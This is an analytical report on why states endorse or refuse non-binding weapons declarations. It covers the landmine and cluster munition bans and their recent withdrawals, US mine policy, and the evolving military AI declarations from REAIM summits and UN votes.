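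A few countries made more specific changes. Switzerland pledged that its army would not use weapons with wide area effects in towns unless it took enough measures to reduce those effects, and rewrote its rules for the 81-millimetre mortar accordingly. The pledge is stricter than the declaration's final text. Ecuador's defence ministry told its forces to avoid using explosive weapons in populated areas. New Zealand now considers the declaration when deciding whether to license arms exports. Belgium added the protection of civilians to its compulsory annual training, though within a broader programme based on NATO policy. None of these countries was bombing cities at the time, so the new rules have not been seriously tested.

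Reporting on civilian casualties changed least. Few endorsing states systematically track the civilians their forces harm, and campaign groups and international organisations still collect most of the figures. The Safe Schools Declaration has a somewhat better record after more than a decade. Human Rights Watch counted more than a dozen countries that had revised their military guidance to protect schools, and UN peacekeepers had stopped deploying in schools.

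The United States had the most advanced system for addressing civilian harm among the states that answered Boillot's survey. Under its August 2022 plan and a later Pentagon instruction, it appointed staff to assess and investigate such harm and set up a centre to share the lessons. But the plan came three months before the Dublin conference, and the United States said in its survey response that its existing practice already reflected the declaration. Boillot found that the system had not led to any restriction on using explosive weapons in populated areas.

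Much of this did not survive the change of government in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms meant to limit harm to civilians. The 2026 National Defense Strategy left out civilian protection. Boillot's review, published in November 2025, still praised the American system, probably because it relied on governments' own answers and on written policies, which can remain in force after the staff who applied them have gone.

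The United States made these cuts without withdrawing its endorsements. It was still on Norway's list for the Safe Schools Declaration in November 2025, and the International Network on Explosive Weapons still lists it as an endorser of the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons. The civilian-harm measures began before the United States endorsed the 2022 declaration and weakened while the endorsement stood, so the endorsement seems to have done little to create or protect them. It is not yet clear how many more civilians have died because of the cuts. Human Rights Watch was still trying to establish whether the cuts had unlawfully increased the risk to civilians.

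### What separated the endorsements from the refusals

The Montreux Document restated existing law, which helped it gain the support of the United States and China, but Russia, India and Israel did not endorse it. A declaration could also gain support without restating existing law. The Hague Code created new promises about missile launches, and three of these five states endorsed it.

States that help draft a declaration do not always endorse it either. The United States and China both helped write the Montreux Document and then endorsed it, but China also took part in talks on the Hague Code and the explosive weapons text and refused both. Drafting gave the United States a chance to weaken paragraph 3.3 of the explosive weapons text, which probably mattered more than being invited to take part. Germany endorsed the Safe Schools text despite losing its argument over it.

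The explanation that best fits the endorsements is that they required little change in military operations. The United States and Russia already exchanged launch notices, American contracts could continue under the Montreux Document, and the Pentagon believed it already met the 2022 declaration's commitments. The same promise can be harder for one state to keep than another. Launch notices, for example, conflict with China's secrecy about its missiles. But operational demands do not explain why China and India have not endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration, which lets each government decide how far to apply the guidelines.

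Governments responded differently to their rivals' choices. India would not act on landmines unless Pakistan did, but it endorsed the Hague Code even though China and Pakistan, its main rivals, had not. Reporting on its missiles did not weaken India's border defences, and India wanted to join the export-control groups. China's and Russia's refusal of the Safe Schools Declaration was apparently a small reason for the United States to endorse it.

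These cases cannot show which factor mattered most, because the factors tend to occur together. A text that restates the law usually places little burden on states, and a state that helps to draft a text can limit that burden. This section also covers only four declarations, and the many others might support different conclusions. American domestic politics may matter too. George W. Bush's administration endorsed the first two texts and Biden's the last two, while Trump's first administration opposed the Safe Schools guidelines and the early drafts on explosive weapons. Only the Hague Code dealt with weapons that the great powers were still competing to improve, and China, whose ballistic missile programme Bondaz and colleagues describe as the world's most dynamic, did not join it.

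## Since 2022: mines and cluster munitions return

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first long war between large regular armies to test the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia had joined neither treaty. Ukraine had joined only the mine ban, so it could lawfully fire cluster shells but not lay anti-personnel mines, though its forces have done both.

### Both weapons in Ukraine

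Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey. Its researchers said in Geneva that the two armies had used at least 13 types. They also described photographs, posted online by Russian forces since late 2023, which indicated that drones had delivered at least four types of anti-personnel mine (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025, transcript). Soldiers' posts are not government statements, but these suggest that the soldiers did not expect to be punished for laying mines.

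There is less evidence about Ukraine. The Monitor found increasing signs that Ukrainian forces used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, but could not establish how many. Ukraine had missed the treaty's June 2010 deadline for destroying its old stocks, so it still had mines when the invasion began.

The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. The munitions' dud rate exceeded the 1% limit that Congress had set for exports, so President Biden waived the limit. The campaign counted at least seven American transfers by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. North Korea apparently supplied Russia, whose forces fired North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025.

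Another American plan could involve Bulgaria, a party to the treaty banning cluster munitions. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress it intended to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. The treaty's exception for joint military operations hardly covers a commercial delivery.

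Anti-personnel mines raised a harder legal problem, because Ukraine could not accept them without breaking the mine ban. Biden's own policy was another obstacle, since in 2022 he had again prohibited American forces from using anti-personnel mines outside Korea. The United States had not exported any since 1992. But in November 2024 his administration agreed to send them to Ukraine and approved a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Washington called this a "limited exception" to its policy, and that it is unclear whether President Trump continued the deliveries.

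The transfer is among the clearest cases since 1997 in which an American government thought anti-personnel mines would help in a war under way. The government went ahead despite its own promise of two years earlier, and even though the recipient was a party to the ban.

### Six withdrawals

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions ban when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. It cited the threat from Russia. The same month, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April.

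All five governments gave formal notice of withdrawal between 27 June and 20 August 2025. The treaty imposes a six-month wait, so Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland had left by late February 2026. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes their stated reason, the "security situation in our region". All five countries border Russia, though Lithuania and Poland do so only at its exclave of Kaliningrad.

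The rule against leaving in wartime probably made these five leave sooner than they would have otherwise, since a government that feared a Russian attack had to leave before it happened.

According to Abramson, three of the five plan to make mines again: Finland, Lithuania and Poland. By October 2026 Finland planned to acquire a million mines. Overton (2026) criticised this decision in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* because of the danger to civilians. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Poland and Finland intended to produce millions.

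The remaining parties met in Geneva in December 2025. Some acknowledged the leavers' security concerns, and the final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. In a Cluster Munition Monitor press release, Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, had already blamed Lithuania's first withdrawal for damaging the mine ban and warned of a "wider domino effect". Lithuania may have made it easier for the others to leave, but they faced the same neighbour and would quite possibly have left anyway.

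### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave the treaty in time to use mines lawfully. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The Monitor called this unlawful. The parties rejected the suspension at the Geneva meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and affirmed that the treaty does not allow it.

The best argument for Ukraine comes from the general law of treaties. A state may suspend a treaty if circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transforms the state's remaining obligations. A full-scale invasion by a neighbour that lays mines itself is certainly a drastic change.

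But the drafters did foresee war, and chose to keep a party under attack bound until the fighting ended. The parties also promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Unlike the declarations of 1868 and 1899, the mine ban applies even in a war with a non-party, so Ukraine remains bound although Russia has not joined. The other parties have the stronger legal case, but they have no practical way to make Ukraine comply while it is fighting for survival.

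### The American memo of December 2025

The United States dropped Biden's mine policy at about the same time. Pete Hegseth set out the change in a 2 December 2025 memo to the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Trump had cancelled Biden's 2022 presidential memorandum, and Hegseth cancelled the March 2023 instructions that implemented it. He called mines a "force multiplier" that helps an outnumbered army delay attackers and steer them towards its other weapons.

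Hegseth gave his policy staff 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a new policy. He wanted it to do five things:

- limit the destruction of existing mines to those that do not work or are unsafe;
- continue the development of advanced weapons for blocking ground;
- give regional commanders a way to identify gaps in their ability to block ground;
- place no geographic limits on planning for mines or using them;
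- give those commanders the authority to use them.

An interim policy attached to the memo took effect at once and already did most of this. Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", much as they could under the 2020 policy. They must notify the defense secretary, but can do so after authorising the use. The policy still rules out persistent mines, except for small numbers used in clearance training. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. Hegseth described these standards as stricter in some respects than the amended CCW protocol. He dropped the limits that Obama and Biden had taken from the Ottawa treaty but kept Bush's rule against persistent mines.

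Hegseth also promised in 2025 that the United States would remain a global leader in clearing unexploded weapons, but a researcher for the Monitor told UN News that the country had frozen funding for the whole sector that year.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final policy since the 90 days ran out. In its April 2026 *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was. Under the memo, the interim rules apply until Hegseth signs a replacement.

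### Mines near Shiraz and cluster munitions from Israel

The letter concerned photographs from the American and Israeli war against Iran. On 26 March 2026 the investigative group Bellingcat reported that images from Shiraz's southern suburbs appeared to show American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, which aircraft scatter from Gator bombs. Four munitions specialists who examined the images for the Washington Post agreed, according to TRT World (2026). Iranian media reported at least one death. CBS News, in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines*, could not verify the images, and the American command declined to comment.

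Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) reports that an American F-16 carried mine-dispensing bombs during the campaign, and that some of the mines lay near a missile base the United States had already attacked. Mines there could have hindered mobile launchers. The identification is fairly convincing, even without an American admission. The last confirmed use of such mines in combat was in the 1991 Gulf War.

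Human Rights Watch's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the use, if confirmed, showed the harm in undoing decades of work to ban these weapons. The harm is real, but neither ban would have forbidden dropping anti-tank mines alone, because the mine ban covers only anti-personnel mines and the cluster munitions treaty excludes mines. Biden's 2022 policy did not forbid it either, since it dealt with anti-personnel mines. Gator bombs normally scatter both kinds, but the images gave no evidence of anti-personnel mines. This could reflect restraint, or it could mean only that nobody photographed them.

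American policy on cluster munitions has moved further from the ban. The American purchase from Israel mentioned above is a three-year contract from September 2025. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against, and 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to the treaty. Researchers have also heard, but could not verify, allegations that the United States, Israel or both used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026.

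Yet on 17 March that year, after Iran had fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israeli cities, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, publicly called the weapons an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch noted that this contradicted American policy and suggested that it might reflect a change of view. More likely Cooper wanted to embarrass an enemy, but his remark still shows that the stigma survives, since accusing Iran of using an ordinary weapon would not have embarrassed it.

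### The latest figures

The campaign published its 2026 cluster munition survey in September and its 2026 landmine survey in November. The table combines their main findings with the list of mine producers from the 2025 edition.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| Governments found to have used them recently | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
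| States that make them or have not ruled it out | 12 (2025) | 18 |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other unexploded weapons | 1,063 |

Of these governments, only Ukraine belonged to the treaty banning the weapon it used. Armed groups laid mines in at least a dozen more countries. Researchers could not establish who had laid mines on the Thai-Cambodian border or fired cluster munitions in Mali. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the mine ban as the five European states left it. Vanuatu joined the cluster munitions ban in September 2025.

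Mine casualties rose by 10% in 2025 to their highest level since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG. About 84% of the victims were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but these explain only part of it. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602, largely because people were returning to land that earlier fighting had contaminated. The planned European factories did not contribute to the 2025 total. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents use mines widely, had the most casualties, with 1,891.

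The rise in cluster munition casualties is more directly connected to current wars. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at nearly 240%. Attacks caused 946 casualties and leftover submunitions caused the other 117, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine.

### Did the bans hold only while armies could do without the weapons?

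A sceptic would say that governments kept these promises while they had little need of the weapons. The five states that left the mine ban had joined when a Russian invasion seemed remote and left when it seemed possible. Ukraine used mines when it was short of soldiers and shells. Biden limited American forces' use of mines to Korea, where they might be needed, then sent mines to Ukraine, which needed them immediately. The ban did not restrain these governments when its influence would have been easiest to see.

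If the sceptic is right, more countries would leave the mine ban as they grow afraid of their neighbours, and some that stay would use mines in war anyway, as Ukraine has. Finland and Poland would sell mines to their allies, reviving a trade that had almost disappeared. The United States would build new anti-personnel mines as it prepares for a possible war with China or Russia. More countries would also leave the cluster munitions ban, as Lithuania did, because those weapons offer more firepower than mines.

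The case for the bans rests first on the states that stayed. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains in both treaties. Besides Ukraine, 161 states remain in the mine ban, and many have enemies or wars of their own. The states that left had to explain themselves, give notice and wait six months. Ukraine looked for a legal basis for suspension, and Washington called its shipments an exception. By the International Court of Justice's reasoning, such justifications tend to confirm a rule. Parties and their partners also continued clearance. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) counts 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

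On this view, membership would stay near its present level, and any further withdrawals would be by Russia's neighbours. The countries that leave would keep their mines in depots unless Russia attacked, and would not export them widely. Some might rejoin after a settlement in Ukraine. The American rules against persistent mines would remain in force through the current administration, as they have through every change of government since Bush.

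The claim that trade has stayed low holds for mines but not for cluster munitions. The only recent government transfers of anti-personnel mines listed in the 2025 survey are the American shipments to Ukraine, although Iran has advertised some for export. The United States has sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, North Korea has apparently sent them to Russia, and Israel has contracted to supply them to the United States. No state party is known to have supplied any of these weapons, but the Bulgarian part of the planned delivery could change that.

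Both interpretations predict that Finland or Poland would lay mines if Russia invaded, so such a war would not show which interpretation is right. The actions of governments that don't face Russia would be more informative, particularly if one with a dangerous border left the mine ban or bought Finnish mines. So far the evidence supports the sceptic's view of states that expect to be invaded, but it supports the view of the bans' defenders for nearly all other states.

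## 2023 to February 2026: military AI declarations lose China and then the United States

Governments began negotiating standards for military AI in February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, which later weakened the bans on mines and cluster munitions. So far they have produced only non-binding declarations. The table shows how the United States and China responded to the main declarations, and to a 2025 statement on AI in general that is easy to confuse with them.

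| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration | February 2023 | Close to 60 by October 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement on AI in general | February 2025 | About 60 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
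| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 on the current list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### The Hague, 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Its Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) invited governments, companies, universities and campaign groups to support 25 points. Most of the points recognised a risk or encouraged research and further talks. The firmest was a promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI.

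China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text, though press accounts differ on China. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) named both among 57 endorsers on 16 February, and Courthouse News also reported from The Hague that China had endorsed the text. Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, a Reuters report from the 2024 summit, likewise counted China among the 2023 endorsers. Waldersee wrote, in a sentence covering both the 2023 and 2024 summits, that around 60 nations, "excluding China", had endorsed a modest blueprint, which is correct for 2024 but not for 2023.

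The Dutch list does not include Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan or Ukraine, though Pakistan and Ukraine both endorsed the next REAIM text. Courthouse News reported that when the conference closed, twenty of the countries attending had not endorsed the Call to Action, for reasons that were not clear.

### The American declaration

The United States unveiled its own declaration at the same summit, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It calls for military AI to comply with the laws of war and to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The first of its ten measures says that states should ensure their armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles. A Lieber Institute commentary of the same name explains that a government that endorses the text therefore takes on work inside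 its defence organisations as well as a political commitment. The Call to Action had only invited states to develop national principles.

Support for the declaration grew while the Biden administration promoted it. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join not China* reported in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined, but not China. The endorsers then included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. By March 2024 there were 54. That month the State Department held a first plenary meeting with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that close to 60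 nations backed the declaration (DefenseScoop, 2024), which appears to be the last public count.

The declaration's present status is unclear. Its endorsements still stand, the United States does not appear to have withdrawn it, and the UN secretary-general still listed it among current initiatives in June 2025. But the work that followed the endorsements seems to have stopped. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, an article written a week after the A Coruña summit, refers to the training and advice for other countries "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that REAIM take over some of it. A non-binding declaration can lapse without an announcement because it has no secretariat or budget that a government must formally close.

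### Seoul, 2024

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. Government representatives from 96 nations attended, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. The resulting Blueprint for Action had 61 supporters, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

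The United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. China's delegation did join the ministerial discussion on the summit's second day, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China had endorsed the Call to Action at the previous REAIM summit, nineteen months earlier.

The Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action. It added a clause on human control of nuclear weapons and another encouraging legal reviews. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) called the Blueprint a step forward, but argued that it would not advance the governance of military AI unless governments committed resources to carrying it out.

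### Two texts from Paris

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, a meeting mainly about civilian AI that produced two texts. In the first, a general statement, the AI Action Summit (2025) promised work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. It also praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The Seoul summit was the AI safety meeting of May 2024, not the REAIM summit held in the same city that September.

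The United States and Britain declined to endorse this general statement. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) counted 61 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India, while *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, gives 60. HCSS also describes the second text, a declaration on maintaining human control in weapon systems that use AI. Only that declaration dealt with military AI, so the American and British refusal to sign the general statement is not evidence of what either government would accept on weapons.

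Britain refused the general statement but endorsed all three REAIM texts. China endorsed the general statement five months after refusing the Seoul Blueprint.

### Russia and the votes at the United Nations

Russia has stayed out of REAIM from the start and is not on the Spanish list of endorsers for 2026. It does take part in the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, which works by consensus. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a 2025 dispute there over which weapons the group should cover. Russia, China, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons. Most other states wanted to remove it, partly because a rule limited to lethal weapons might not cover those that injure people or destroy property.

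Countries also disagreed over what the law already requires of the people who use such weapons. Most accepted the group chairman's proposed phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan argued that the laws of war already implicitly require this. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful ways to comply with the law but not legal requirements themselves. That September, 42 parties said they were ready to begin negotiations based on the chairman's draft, but did not specify whether the result should be binding.

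The great powers' positions are easier to compare in the General Assembly, which records votes. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The second passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and that China, India and Israel were among those that abstained. The United States voted in favour, but the resolution only set up two days of consultations, and Human Rights Watch reports that the United States had vigorously opposed any mandate to negotiate a treaty.

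A year later, on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted its third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi in voting against it, and China abstained again.

The new resolution was weaker in one respect than the one the United States had supported. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not arrange more consultations. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that wants a treaty, called this unfortunate in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and said it was extremely disappointing that the text did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating one. But the resolution also asked the parties to the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument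 "with a view to future negotiations", which the United States may have found harder to accept. Bruun and colleagues link the change in the American position partly to the new administration.

The same day, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to pass a wider resolution on military AI sponsored by REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not take part. The resolution did little more than arrange three days of informal discussions in Geneva for June 2026. The United States had therefore opposed a modest text from REAIM's founders two months before the next REAIM summit.

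### A Coruña, 2026

Spain was due to host the third summit in September 2025 but postponed it until 4 and 5 February 2026. Five regional consultations were held during 2025 to prepare for it. The United States took part in the one for Europe and North America in June, according to Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, so the Trump administration was still involved in the process then. Both the United States and China attended the summit in A Coruña, though Horowitz and Kahn note that their delegations were substantially smaller than in Seoul.

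Neither China nor the United States endorsed the Pathways to Action. Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed the text on 5 February. By 26 February the number was 40, according to RSIS. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45.

Because the number of endorsements kept rising, the fairest comparison is between those announced at about the time of each summit. In Seoul, 61 of 96 states endorsed the Blueprint, or nearly two thirds. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 endorsed the Pathways, or about two fifths. Ten more states endorsed the Pathways later, but it still had 16 fewer endorsements than the Blueprint.

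The membership also changed by more than the difference between the totals. Only 33 of the 57 names on the Dutch list from 2023 are on the Spanish one. Besides the United States and China, the 24 missing names include Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malaysia, Qatar and Rwanda. The Spanish list adds 12 names, including Pakistan, Ukraine, Kenya, Austria and Ireland.

Governments that fear a Russian attack had not all turned against limits on military AI in general. Poland and the three Baltic states had co-sponsored the General Assembly's military AI resolution two months earlier. All four also left the landmine ban, and Finland, the only other country to leave it, endorsed the Pathways, as did Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

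Afina found that many states in the 2025 consultations preferred to discuss military AI at the UN rather than in a separate process. Spain seems to have taken this preference into account. Revista Española de Defensa (2026), the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, reports a formal call at the summit to bring the summit's conclusions into the UN's open debates.

### Whether the demands grew

The three REAIM texts changed as follows on four subjects.

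| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Work to keep humans responsible for decisions; ensure human oversight | Never transfer responsibility to machines; maintain human judgement and control over the use of force | Set clear chains of command; write accountability into doctrine and procedures; use AI to support human judgement, not replace it |
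| Testing | Recognise that adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | Hold further discussions on measures such as rigorous testing | Put testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement; link each system to the uses for which it was tested |
| Information sharing | Exchange good practices and lessons learned | Exchange information and consult; encourage steps to build confidence | Share policies, oversight arrangements and legal review methods where national security allows; consider crisis communications |
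| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No clause |

The demands grew most clearly on testing. In 2023 the endorsing governments recognised that adopting AI too early could cause inadvertent harm, but also warned that adopting it too late could put an army at a disadvantage. By 2026 the text asked governments to include testing in their rules for buying equipment. Under the Pathways, a system would be approved only for the use the army had tested. If an army had tested an image-recognition system on warships at sea, it would need to test it again before using it to find lorries in a town. The text also asks armed forces to consider risk assessments before deployment and to keep records that investigators can follow after an incident.

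Progress on human responsibility was more mixed. The Pathways name practical tools, such as after-action reviews, digital forensics and a national official in charge of responsible AI, and they cover failures to act as well as decisions. But they omit the Blueprint's reference to "human judgement and control over the use of force" (REAIM, 2024). The 2026 text makes the degree of human involvement depend on the setting, the system's abilities, the operator's training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits. These are sensible considerations, but they give critics less to hold a government to than the earlier phrase did.

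Governments made the provisions on information sharing more detailed but also easier to avoid. They added a list of things to disclose and possible visits to one another's facilities. But all of this is voluntary and "as appropriate", and the two most specific items apply only where national security allows, so an army would not have to reveal how a targeting system works or how often it fails.

The 2024 REAIM Blueprint included a clause on human control over nuclear use, which was dropped from the 2026 text. The clause added no new commitment for the United States, Britain and France. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 working paper in which the three countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to nuclear use, and the Blueprint used the same phrase. China had not been part of that paper, so the clause would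 have been a new commitment for it.

The wording of the commitments became slightly looser as they covered more. In 2023 the endorsing governments said that "we will work to ensure" human responsibility. REAIM's Pathways invited governments, companies and others to take each step "as applicable", and many steps begin with words such as "consider", "encourage" and "promote". The request for legal reviews of weapons is among the firmer ones, but it applies only in line with each state's existing legal obligations. The Pathways also cover more distant risks than the earlier texts, and warn that methods of checking AI systems may fall behind artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence.

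The declarations therefore became more demanding about how armed forces should manage their AI systems internally, and less demanding about nuclear weapons and the use of force. None of the three calls for governments to give up a weapon, submit to outside inspection or report on their progress.

### What the global commission wanted

At the first REAIM summit, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an independent group of lawyers, computer scientists and other specialists that included Horowitz. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), gave REAIM a more ambitious proposal to draw on. South Korea presented the report at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, five months before the A Coruña summit.

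The report makes five core recommendations. The Pathways adopted two, according to RSIS: basing military AI on ethical principles and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the other three:

- a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise nuclear weapons under human control;
- a permanent forum for dialogue on military AI;
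- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build their capacity.

The third omission is less complete than the other two, because the Pathways encourage regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which could serve some of the same functions without a central body. The gap is much wider on nuclear weapons. The commission wanted a binding agreement and the Blueprint had included a non-binding promise, but the Pathways contain neither.

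The commission also wanted to rule out some uses of AI altogether. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, described a proposed ban on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously as one of the report's "red lines" in its *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM* (2025). The Pathways take note of the commission's report and recommendations but do not prohibit any use of AI.

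## Why a state refuses a promise that has no legal force

Neither the United States nor China appears to have explained publicly why it refused to endorse the Pathways to Action, though Russia has given its reasons. Commentators have suggested several reasons for the American and Chinese refusals, and the two governments' statements on related subjects support some of these better than others.

### What the three governments have said

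The closest thing to an American explanation is the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a different text, the 2025 UN resolution on military AI. In it, American diplomats wrote that the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and over American "warfighters". They added that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, but they welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". REAIM is outside the UN, so if anything this was a reason to endorse the Pathways.

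Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives an English version of the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the A Coruña summit. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that countries should abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He wanted rules based on broad consensus, with the UN "playing its due role". The account gives no reason why China declined to endorse the declaration.

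The ministry had said just as little in 2024. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the Blueprint (Fortune, 2024). According to a news report carried by WZDM, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not say why China had refused it. Mao pointed reporters to the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which President Xi Jinping had put forward in October 2023. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that Mao also called for countries to reach consensus on standards for military AI through dialogue.

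In a paper for the UN's June 2026 meeting on military AI, Russia called the REAIM summits "of destructive nature" (Russian Federation, 2026). It argued that a narrow circle of states was writing standards there and would later impose them on everyone else as "ready-made solutions". It also objected to the word "responsible", since nobody had settled who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, or by what criteria. In Russia's view, the concept would give a few leading countries complete freedom of action while holding back the rest. Russia also had a grievance against the organisers, who excluded it from the 2024 summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI in Military* (2024).

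Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gives the most detailed account of Chinese and American motives, and Geopolitechs summarises it. Beijing Daily belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, so the analysis may reflect official thinking, but it is commentary and not a government statement.

### Fear that a declaration will harden into law

A government may refuse a harmless text because it expects a more harmful one to follow. American diplomats have expressed this fear about another non-binding text, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A separate US *Explanation of vote*, on regional security, rejected the goals as part of a programme of "soft global governance inconsistent with U.S. sovereignty".

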